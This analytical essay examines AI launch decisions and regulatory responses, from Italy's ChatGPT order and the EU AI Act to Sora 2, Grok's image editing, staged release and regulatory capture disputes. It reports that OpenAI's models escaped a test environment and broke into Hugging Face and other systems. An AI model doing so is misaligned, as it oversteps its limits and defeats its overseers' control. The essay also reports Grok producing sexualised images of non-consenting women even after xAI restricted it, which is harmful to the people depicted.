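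Italy's order came 120 days after ChatGPT launched. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order restricted OpenAI's processing of users' data without banning the chatbot itself, but the service couldn't run without that processing, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate.

The Garante then told OpenAI what it would have to do to come back. The conditions, in Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), had deadlines attached:

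- By 30 April, OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, and show it to Italians before they signed up.
- It had to stop claiming that its contract with users justified training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead. (The latter lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on people's rights.)
- People had to be able to object to the use of their data for training, including people who had never used ChatGPT, and to have false statements about them corrected or erased.
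- An age question at sign-up had to come immediately, and a working age verification system by 30 September.
- OpenAI also had to run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites by 15 May.

Service resumed on 28 April, after four weeks. In that time, the Garante got OpenAI to add a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), though otherwise scathing about European enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), credits the order with changes that OpenAI wouldn't have made voluntarily.

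The Garante had a much harder time punishing OpenAI for what it had done before the order. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that in December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, after finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had failed to inform people properly. It also faulted the company for not reporting the March 2023 breach to it, not having age checks and not running the information campaign, and it ordered a new six-month campaign.

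OpenAI went to court, and in March 2025 a judge in Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the decision to fine the company. WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) confirms that the annulment covered both the fine and the campaign order.

The reason was jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company answers chiefly to the regulator of the country where it has its main or only EU base. OpenAI had no EU base when it launched ChatGPT, so every national regulator could act against it. It told the court that it had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 Ireland's regulator formally recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's European establishment. The Garante had opened its formal case three weeks earlier, and argued that it could still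 punish violations that had ended before Ireland took over. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) found no legal basis for treating those violations differently. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and held that the Garante had opened the case lawfully but should have handed it to Ireland in February 2024.

PPC Land points out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law. But the ruling matters to companies deciding when to launch. Under it, a company can enter the European market without a base there, open one while regulators are still investigating, and so move unfinished cases to a regulator of its choice. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose Ireland to escape the Garante, and the company says it created the subsidiary before the order, but other companies could now use this route deliberately.

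Other regulators did less than Italy's. Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation into ChatGPT on 4 April 2023, Clifford Chance (2023) noted, and authorities in France, Germany, Spain and Poland also looked into it. As of March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Italy's decision was still the only final one in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period.

The same analysis describes a case in which a regulator intervened earlier. In June 2024 Ireland's data protection authority persuaded Meta to pause a plan to train its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta went ahead almost a year later, in May 2025, with clearer notices, easier ways to object, and technical measures to remove identifying details. The comparison with ChatGPT is loose because this dispute was about training rather than a launch, but Meta made its changes before using the data, while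 OpenAI made its changes after it had trained and released its model.

### Altman in Washington and Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke safety standards. Licensing would have applied above some threshold of capability, so the proposal was mainly about future models, and existing ones would probably have stayed on sale.

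About a week later he told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if that proved too difficult. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible, accused him of attempted blackmail. Altman clarified his remarks the next day, The Japan Times reported. The two met in person and said afterwards that they agreed about regulation.

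The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since a person can favour licensing future systems and dislike a particular European draft. But OpenAI had also been lobbying on that draft since at least September 2022, according to documents obtained under freedom of information rules and published by Time magazine in June 2023. In a paper sent to EU officials that September, the company argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk merely because someone might use them in a high-risk way. OpenAI said that policymakers had asked for its views.

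Ten weeks before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI was lobbying European officials about the law that would later govern it. The lobbying was not pre-release engagement, but it shows that the company had the contacts to give notice of the launch if it had wanted to.

### Did ChatGPT cause the EU's rules on general-purpose models?

Drafts of the EU's AI Act only partly support the common claim that ChatGPT caught European lawmakers unprepared and forced them to add general-purpose AI to a law that had not covered it.

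The European Commission's original proposal of April 2021 ignored general-purpose AI. It sorted AI systems by intended purpose, so a program for screening job applicants was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A model that could do both had no obvious place. EU governments noticed the gap while negotiating in the Council, and in November 2021 the Slovenian presidency added an article that exempted developers of general-purpose systems and put the duties on whoever gave the system a particular purpose. In May 2022 the French presidency instead proposed obligations for developers whose general-purpose systems could end up in high-risk uses.

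The member states' ambassadors agreed the text of the Council's position on 18 November 2022, before ChatGPT's launch, so it was not a reaction to the launch, although the Council formally adopted it six days afterwards, on 6 December. Under the Council's text, a general-purpose system that might be used for a high-risk purpose would have to meet requirements designed for high-risk systems. The Commission would work out later how to adapt those requirements. A developer could avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in good faith in its instructions.

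Parliament's text of June 2023 instead regulated the underlying model directly, which it called a "foundation model", regardless of its use. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, document the model and register it in an EU database before putting it on the market. Makers of generative systems would also have to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

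The final Act, which EU negotiators agreed in December 2023, kept the idea of regulating models directly but divided them into two tiers. All providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for open models. Only models posing "systemic risk" require safety evaluations and incident reports. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a level that few models had reached in 2023. (These duties have applied since August 2025.)

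| Text | Date | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal | April 2021 | None |
| Slovenian draft | November 2021 | Duties fall on whoever gives the system a purpose |
| French draft | May 2022 | Duties for developers if high-risk use is possible |
| Council position | Agreed November 2022 | High-risk rules, adapted later, with an exit for developers who exclude such uses |
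| *ChatGPT launches* | *30 November 2022* | |
| Parliament position | June 2023 | Direct duties on every foundation model, with extra ones for generative AI |
| Final Act | Agreed December 2023 | Basic duties for all models, safety duties for the most capable |

ChatGPT can't have caused the EU to regulate general-purpose AI, because the Council had already agreed to do so. It probably did affect the form of the regulation, since the change from regulating possible uses to regulating the model itself came after the launch, when every member of Parliament could try a chatbot at home. There were also other influences. Image generators had set off a fight over copyright in the second half of 2022, and GPT-4 came out in March 2023 while Parliament was still drafting.

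The launch of ChatGPT also produced opposition to the rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties on foundation models with codes of conduct. By then France had a promising developer of its own, Mistral, founded five months after ChatGPT appeared. This fits Callander's race between policymakers and a new industry fairly well. ChatGPT's popularity persuaded politicians that they needed to regulate, and within a year it had also helped create companies that wanted weaker regulation and had government support.

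### The White House commitments

The United States had no comparable bill under way. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test new models before release, share information about risks with governments and each other, and protect unreleased model weights from theft. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content and to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. Eight more companies joined in September.

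Eight months after ChatGPT, the leading American developers publicly accepted that testing should come before launch. Their commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the best then available, so the companies didn't have to test anything they were already selling. They could choose the outside testers themselves. No agency could penalise a company that broke the commitments, which gave officials no say over release dates.

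The document described the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Writing a week after OpenAI's staff and investors had forced the board to take Altman back, Lostri and colleagues argued that commercial pressure would defeat any safeguard that depended on a company restraining itself. They compared the commitments to decades of voluntary cybersecurity frameworks that had failed to make software secure. They are persuasive about unenforced promises, but they underrate what these commitments led to, since the companies' acceptance of outside testing made it easier for the US government to sign formal testing agreements with developers a year later.

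### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that makes short videos with sound, on 30 September 2025. It came with an app for sharing the videos in a feed, at first by invitation in the United States and Canada. Within days the feed was full of videos of SpongeBob, Pikachu and other characters whose owners had not given permission.

This followed from OpenAI's decision to allow copyrighted characters to appear unless their owners asked it to block them. Copyright normally requires anyone who wants to use a character to get the owner's permission first. The Wall Street Journal reported just before the launch that OpenAI had been telling studios and talent agencies about the policy over the previous week, and that it wouldn't accept a blanket request covering all of a studio's work. OpenAI therefore notified the industry rather than government, and did so too late for anyone to change the plan.

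The app did the opposite for living people and required their consent. To appear in a video, a person had to record themselves and choose who could use their likeness. OpenAI could evidently build a system based on consent, but had decided against one for characters.

OpenAI reversed the decision after three days. On 3 October Altman wrote that rights holders would get more detailed control over their characters, similar to the opt-in system for likenesses, and that OpenAI hoped to share revenue with those who took part. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the largest studios, still objected. It said on 6 October that infringing videos had proliferated and that OpenAI, not the rights holders, was responsible for preventing them.

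Minoru Kiuchi, the Japanese minister responsible for intellectual property strategy, called manga and anime irreplaceable treasures and said his government had asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright. Later in October, CODA, a trade association whose members include Studio Ghibli and Bandai Namco, asked OpenAI to stop using its members' work for training without permission. CODA pointed out that Japanese law generally requires permission beforehand and has no system that exempts users from liability when the owner fails to object. It argued that OpenAI's opt-out policy therefore could not replace the permission requirement in Japan.

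OpenAI also had to tighten its rules on depicting dead people, who can't record themselves giving consent. After users made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr., it paused depictions of him on 16 October at his estate's request and let representatives of recently deceased public figures ask for the same.

For a while, launching first seemed to have worked for OpenAI. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Outsiders cannot tell whether the launch helped OpenAI get the deal, since a company with its reach might have obtained a licence anyway. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the app, less than six months after opening it, and the Disney agreement collapsed. No regulator had ordered the closure, which news reports attributed to computing costs and a decision to concentrate on other products.

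### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, xAI gave users of X, Musk's social network, an easy way to edit any picture posted there by asking Grok. Many users asked it to undress women, usually by putting them in a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the woman's own photograph.

Three organisations and an independent researcher, Genevieve Oh, tried to measure the scale, but they counted different things. The organisations were the European research group AI Forensics, the New York Times, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that X had sued in 2023.

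| Who counted | Period | Method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Sample of 20,000 images made by Grok | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Count of images posted by Grok's account on X | About 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudified" someone |
| New York Times | Nine days to 8 January | Automated classification of images posted by Grok | At least 1.8 million of 4.4 million were sexualised images of women |
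| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images, scaled up | About 3 million sexualised images, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children |

The last three estimates work out at roughly 160,000, 200,000 and 270,000 images a day, so they agree more closely than their totals suggest. CCDH's figure is the highest partly because it included men and children. However, CCDH classified finished images without examining the requests behind them, so it couldn't tell how many showed a real person who hadn't consented, rather than an invented person or the user. Estimates of children's ages from appearance are also uncertain. Musk said in mid-January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok. His statement and CCDH's findings could both be true, because CCDH counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

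Governments reacted faster to Grok than they had to ChatGPT. India's technology ministry sent X a formal notice on 2 January. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within a week after that. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on 12 January, and California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later. The European Commission started proceedings against X under its Digital Services Act on 26 January.

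xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, on 9 January. This reduced the volume and made users easier to identify, but British ministers objected that it turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X said it had introduced technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers as well. The three Asian countries had lifted their blocks by early February after the company gave assurances.

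After xAI restricted Grok, fewer sexualised images appeared publicly on X, but users could still privately get much of what the company had said it would prevent. Nine Reuters reporters tested the restricted Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second.

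Several legal measures followed, though most were already under way. In 2025 Britain's Parliament had made it a crime to create intimate images of adults without their consent. The government brought the offence into force on 6 February 2026 and promised to ban tools designed to make such images. On 13 January the US Senate passed a bill that would let victims sue the people who make them. It had passed a version in 2024, but that bill went no further. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to add a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images to the AI Act. This ban was the newest of the measures and the closest to a rule about what a developer may launch.

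Of the three products, Grok's image editor would have benefited most from testing before launch. Apps that undress people in photographs had existed since 2019, so xAI could have predicted that some users would ask Grok to do the same. A tester could have found the problem in an afternoon by uploading a picture and making that request.

### How the three corrections compare

| | ChatGPT | Sora 2 | Grok's image editing |
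|---|---|---|---|
| Time from launch to first major change | About 5 months | 3 days | About 3 weeks |
| Main source of pressure | One national regulator | Studios, later Japan | Several governments at once |
| Who bore the cost meanwhile | People whose data OpenAI had used; Italian users during the block | Owners of characters; families of the dead | Women and children in the pictures |
| What could not be undone | Training on personal data | Videos already copied elsewhere | Images already seen and saved |

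How quickly the companies responded had little to do with how bad the harm was. Grok's undressed images of women were a worse injury than Sora 2's unauthorised SpongeBob videos, yet OpenAI announced a change for the studios within days, while women on X waited weeks. The studios were few, knew what they owned, and could threaten an expensive lawsuit. Women whose pictures Grok had altered might not know which law applied, and in several countries the relevant law wasn't yet in force. Their position improved when governments threatened to cut off access to whole markets.

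OpenAI's two attempts at an opt-out also had different lasting results. The opt-out for characters in Sora failed almost at once, and by the time the app closed, the working assumption was that a studio would license its characters or keep them out. The opt-out for personal data in ChatGPT survived. The Garante allowed OpenAI to choose legitimate interest over consent, so people who don't want their data used for training generally have to find the form and object. By the time European regulators agreed on general guidance about this in December 2024, hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT, and none of them had Disney's bargaining power.

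## Why developers launch early or hold back

OpenAI presented ChatGPT's launch as a way to get feedback, while Roose's sources also pointed to fear of a rival. Both accounts can be true, since companies often have several reasons for choosing a release date. Outsiders can't observe motives, but they can look for the behavior each motive would lead to. A company that launches to learn would likely slow down once it knows a system is dangerous, while one that launches to beat a rival would likely keep going for as long as the rival does.

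### Learning from use

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing successive systems early so that society and the company learn from their use. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) bases the policy on how the company expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at every kind of mental work, to arrive. OpenAI once expected a sudden leap, in which case developers could use today's weaker systems only to rehearse, and should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems, which would let developers learn from each one how to make the next one safe while everyone else gets used to the technology in small steps.

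According to OpenAI, people who expected AI to advance in a leap saw the release of ChatGPT as bad for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw it as a chance to learn.

Altman was still defending early release in 2026. In an August interview, summarised in Chinese by 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访：AI还没有到iPhone时刻，不缺技术缺交互* (2026), he said OpenAI releases each generation of models to more than 100 million users as soon as it can and watches for failures. In November he told a New York Times conference that contact with reality was the only way his company knew to make AI safe. 凤凰网's *奥特曼：必须平衡AI安全与发展，没法让所有人满意* (2026), a Chinese report of the event, notes that OpenAI's agents had by then broken into several outside computer systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, incidents that Altman called lessons.

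OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July after escaping from a test environment, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This is awkward evidence for iterative deployment, because the company learned of the danger from a test and not from its customers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a better example. The company drew on data about how people had used its earlier models to make GPT-4 harder to jailbreak, that is, to trick into doing what its safeguards should prevent. It would have struggled to invent the same variety of tricks in its own tests.

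Developers' wish to learn from a release explains some launches better than others. OpenAI had little need to launch Sora 2 to find out that film studios would object to its use of their characters, because the studios owned the rights and OpenAI had told them about the policy beforehand.

The most common objection to iterative deployment is that it tests models on the public. Patients in a drug trial agree to take part, and the researchers must stop if the drug proves too harmful. Chatbot users agree at most to terms of service that few of them read. Other people, like the women whose photographs Grok altered, agree to nothing. People harmed by a model may also gain little from what the developer learns, since the improvements arrive in the next model.

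OpenAI answers that a long period of secret development would leave society less prepared, and that the policy has limits. It said in 2025 that if a model's risks outweighed its benefits, it might test the model only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model had made but not the model itself. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, it must have safeguards in place even during development. An internal group recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, under the oversight of a board committee. In November 2026 OpenAI also said it was bringing in independent researchers from METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, to assess its systems.

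Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objects that the company's 2025 statement favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Such evidence is hardest to get for the risks that matter most, because a rare or delayed harm is unlikely to appear in a few weeks of testing.

Iterative deployment also works only if the next model resembles the last. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. Altman argued in August that the predicted catastrophe had not happened and that people should update their forecasts. This is a fair reply to anyone who expected ChatGPT itself to cause a disaster, but it has little force against people who worry about much more capable systems, because they too would have expected the earlier ones to be survivable.

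Altman also said that people adapt slowly. He had expected GPT-4 to transform the software business immediately in 2023, but customers kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools. He welcomed this inertia because it makes the transition smoother. But if habits take years to change, society can adjust much less in the few months between models than the policy's defenders suggest.

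### GPT-2: holding back in stages

The first prominent case of a frontier developer holding back was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI therefore did not publish the whole model at once, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what it did instead.

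| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to the public |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

Larger versions of GPT-2 generally write more reliably, so OpenAI could study how people used a weaker version before it released a stronger one. It gave four universities and research institutes earlier access to the larger versions. Cornell tested whether generated disinformation could fool people, a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model, and researchers in Oregon and Texas worked on bias and on detecting generated text. OpenAI staff also discussed the risks with defence and intelligence officials and spoke about the release in Congress. These talks were a form of engagement before release, but no government had any say in the schedule.

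OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 on websites and forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. It divided possible abusers into three groups: people with few skills, people who could build a tool such as a spam bot, and well-funded organizations such as intelligence services. People in the first two groups discussed misusing the model, but OpenAI found no direct misuse on public forums and no sign that anyone there was writing code for it. Most of the people discussing it understood little about machine learning, and their interest had faded by May. The monitoring could not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals, who don't usually plan in public. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

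A student in Munich soon replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish the result after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to prove that it could be done. By the autumn, withholding the full version of GPT-2 would have done little to protect the public.

It is hard to tell whether delaying GPT-2's full release helped. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous, and either would explain why the forums stayed quiet. Solaiman, who led the work at OpenAI, later noted that some researchers still recommend staged release while others dispute it. In a 2025 statement, OpenAI described GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" from a time when it expected a sudden leap. Brundage, who worked on the release, accused OpenAI of rewriting its history. He has a good case, because the GPT-2 team used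 findings from each version to decide how to handle the next, which is close to what the company now calls iterative deployment. The GPT-2 release is also evidence that a developer can be cautious and still learn from use.

### Competition and the fear of a race

Journalists and former insiders most often attribute early launches to competition. For ChatGPT, the evidence comes mainly from Roose's anonymous sources. Immediate revenue doesn't explain that launch well, since the chatbot was free. Executives seem to have worried more about losing their company's competitive position than about missing sales.

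By 2026, far more money was involved. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A delay of a few weeks risks only part of a company's income, but it also lets customers try a competitor's model while investors are watching.

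Competition can also lead a developer to wait, if it fears that its own launch will make others hurry. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI called this "acceleration risk" and warned that a race could lower safety standards, spread bad habits through the industry and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI had already addressed this danger in its charter, a statement of its principles, by promising to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI and to help it instead.

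GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI released it in March 2023. The company says it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch, partly out of concern that racing between developers could lower safety standards and speed up AI development. More than 50 outside experts in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity and disinformation looked for dangerous behaviour. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. It found early versions ineffective at both, but it did not have access to the final version, which was more capable in some relevant ways.

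OpenAI also recruited forecasters, chosen for their record in forecasting competitions, to predict how different launch plans would affect the race. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less than GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI described the method as experimental and did not publish the size of the predicted effects. A separate analysis concluded that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by increasing demand for competing products there.

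OpenAI did not wait the extra six months. That alone doesn't show that its concern was insincere, because waiting may have had little benefit and would have kept the model from customers. But while working on GPT-4, the company had hurried out ChatGPT for fear of losing a race, setting off the kind of race it was holding back GPT-4 to avoid. Quieter publicity might not have helped either. ChatGPT had spread after a quiet launch, and OpenAI acknowledged in its report that a quiet launch does little to prevent a race when anyone can easily try a new ability.

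Anthropic had its own chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but decided not to release it first. It opened Claude to customers in March 2023, after ChatGPT had created the market. According to a passage quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, holding Claude back showed the company's willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke.

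Anthropic gave up the chance to make the first hugely popular chatbot, and the attention and investment that would have followed. It gained a reputation for restraint, though nobody can say how much that was worth. The decision evidently didn't ruin the business, given Anthropic's later revenue. It is doubtful that the decision slowed the race, because Anthropic was reportedly the rival that OpenAI's executives feared. Hearing about an unreleased product may make a competitor hurry as much as seeing it on sale would.

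The restraint did not become a lasting policy either. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of one critic's charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as at the frontier. The charge concerns an impression, which is weaker than a promise, but if it is right, the company gave up on avoiding a race once it was able to lead one.

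### When holding back is informative

Any developer can say that it cares about safety, and careless developers have as much reason to say so as careful ones. Political scientists who study threats between states have long worked on the same problem. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that a person can't credibly reveal private information when others know she would benefit from misrepresenting it. Brundage's *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* applies the same concern to competitors, who need to know that a rival is taking precautions before they can safely stop cutting corners.

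The usual solution is a costly signal. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines one as a statement or action whose sender will pay a price for backing down or failing to follow through. The price can be political, reputational or monetary. The report describes four ways to create it:

- Tying hands means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test every model.
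- Sunk costs are paid at the start and can't be recovered, as with a large investment in testing facilities.
- Installment costs fall due over time, as when a company agrees to continuing inspections.
- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back later. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is an example.

For restraint to be informative, it has to cost a careless developer more than it brings in. Let *R* be the value of the good reputation that a developer gets by holding a model back. Let *C* be the net cost of doing so, which is lower for a careful developer because it also values the harm avoided. Observers can tell the two kinds apart when

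*C* (careful) < *R* < *C* (careless).

If *R* is larger than both costs, everyone holds back and the decision tells observers nothing.

Suppose, for example, that half of all developers are careful, and that careful developers hold back a risky model 80 per cent of the time while careless ones do so 20 per cent of the time. A developer that holds back then has an 80 per cent chance of being careful. If holding back brings so much free publicity that careless developers do it 70 per cent of the time, that chance falls to 53 per cent, barely above the 50 per cent for developers as a whole. These numbers are invented, but they show why the benefits of restraint matter as much as its drawbacks.

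| Decision | What it cost the developer | What the developer gained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Little revenue, because OpenAI had no product to sell; some standing among researchers who favour open publication | Press attention, research partners |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Months of sales and of lead over competitors | A better product; ChatGPT kept the public's attention in the meantime |
| Claude, 2022 | The chance to be first with a popular chatbot | A reputation for caution |

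By this test, GPT-2 is the weakest evidence of how OpenAI would behave when money was at stake. Delaying GPT-4 cost more, but it also improved the product, so a purely commercial company might have accepted some of the delay. *Decoding Intentions* says that OpenAI also sent a signal by publishing a detailed account of GPT-4's risks at launch, but that the rush around ChatGPT overshadowed it.

The report rates Claude's delay more highly, as an installment cost that Anthropic paid in lost revenue. This rating relies somewhat on hindsight. A decision's value as evidence of a company's intentions depends on the cost the company expected, and in 2022 even OpenAI's staff did not know how popular a chatbot would be. Anthropic may have thought it was giving up only a modest head start. Few outsiders knew that Claude existed, so the decision could not reassure many people until Anthropic or others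 described it.

Toner was on OpenAI's board when she helped write this favourable account of Anthropic, a competitor, and she had little to gain at OpenAI by praising it. Altman met her to discuss the paper and later wrote in an email that it had put the company at risk during a Federal Trade Commission investigation, according to a New York Times report cited by Futurism. A source cited by The Decoder claimed that he then tried to turn other directors against her. Altman reportedly called his own conduct "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative.

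### Safety and scarcity

In August 2026, OpenAI said it would slow development of Astra, a model it had not yet released, until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the model. Eleven days later, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its other model work. Anthropic had just said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, so OpenAI was losing ground to its main competitor while both companies prepared to sell shares.

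OpenAI's pause shows that competition alone does not decide release dates. The company had committed itself by publishing its thresholds in advance, and ignoring them would have been embarrassing. Toner, who by then had criticized the company for almost three years, called the pause a positive sign.

OpenAI may also have paused to keep researchers from leaving. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have gone without a pause. Freedman thought the effort was legitimate, so safety and staff retention may both have been motives. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that had required it to slow down. If the new version had allowed Astra to proceed without better safeguards, that would have been strong evidence against the safety explanation. Anthropic's decision to continue does not prove that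 it cared less about safety, because a company with stronger safeguards has less reason to stop.

Sceptics also suspect developers of withholding models for publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to sell implies that it is impressive. This suspicion has become harder to avoid as restricted releases have become more common. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) points to a TIME article on the trend, which covers models for biology as well as cybersecurity. GPT-2 offers some support for the idea that withholding a model attracts attention, since OpenAI blamed press coverage for much of the early talk about misusing it. But attention can be a side effect, and OpenAI's researchers treated it as a nuisance.

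A shortage of computing power can look like caution too, as *The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026) argued about Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview. The timing of wider access can help distinguish these motives. A developer short of chips should open access when it gets more, whatever the state of its safeguards, while one worried about misuse should wait for better safeguards even if it has chips to spare. A developer that mainly wants publicity has little reason to make paying customers wait once media coverage fades.

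### Influence over the rules

Developers' motives for engaging with regulation are disputed. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his claim that the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, who wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

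The charge that established developers support regulation to hold back newcomers makes economic sense. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is about the same for a small company as for a large one. If a safety report costs $5 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue will hardly notice, while one with $20 million may have to give up. Established developers could therefore support rules that hurt them a little because those rules hurt newcomers more, and public fear makes such rules easier to pass.

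Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The investor Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied at length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that the company would prefer a single federal standard but had supported California's law, SB 53, because Congress was moving too slowly. The law requires developers to publish safety plans but exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic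 customers, so damaging them would make no sense.

The exemption is the strongest argument in this reply. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $7 billion a year, so the law it supported applied to Anthropic but not to the startups Sacks said he was protecting. The argument about customers is weaker. A company can want startups that build on its models to thrive and still prefer not to compete with new ones that train their own.

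However, SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, which already published a safety policy, so its support is weaker evidence than support for a more demanding rule would be. The political risk was greater, as Sacks's attack showed. A company interested only in profit might have decided that the White House's goodwill was worth more than a disclosure law in one state.

Sacks and Amodei resumed the argument in August 2026, after Sacks had left his White House role. The investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, and Sacks repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied to Baker on X that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors, and that whether regulation leads to capture depends on its content. Sacks then wrote that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the US offices that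 license drivers, and that models would wait for approval while China raced ahead. Kahn mostly sides with Amodei. He compares AI to restaurants, where large chains find compliance easier but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 places to eat. The comparison understates Sacks's concern about market entry, since opening a restaurant takes far less capital than training a frontier model. But the capital required also suggests that the price of computing power keeps out far more newcomers than safety reporting requirements do.

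OpenAI had faced a similar accusation in 2023, when Altman called for licensing in his Senate testimony. That June, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that some AI executives wanted regulation to form a cartel protected from startups and open-source competition. In October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. Both critics had interests of their own, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups and Meta was publishing the weights of its models.

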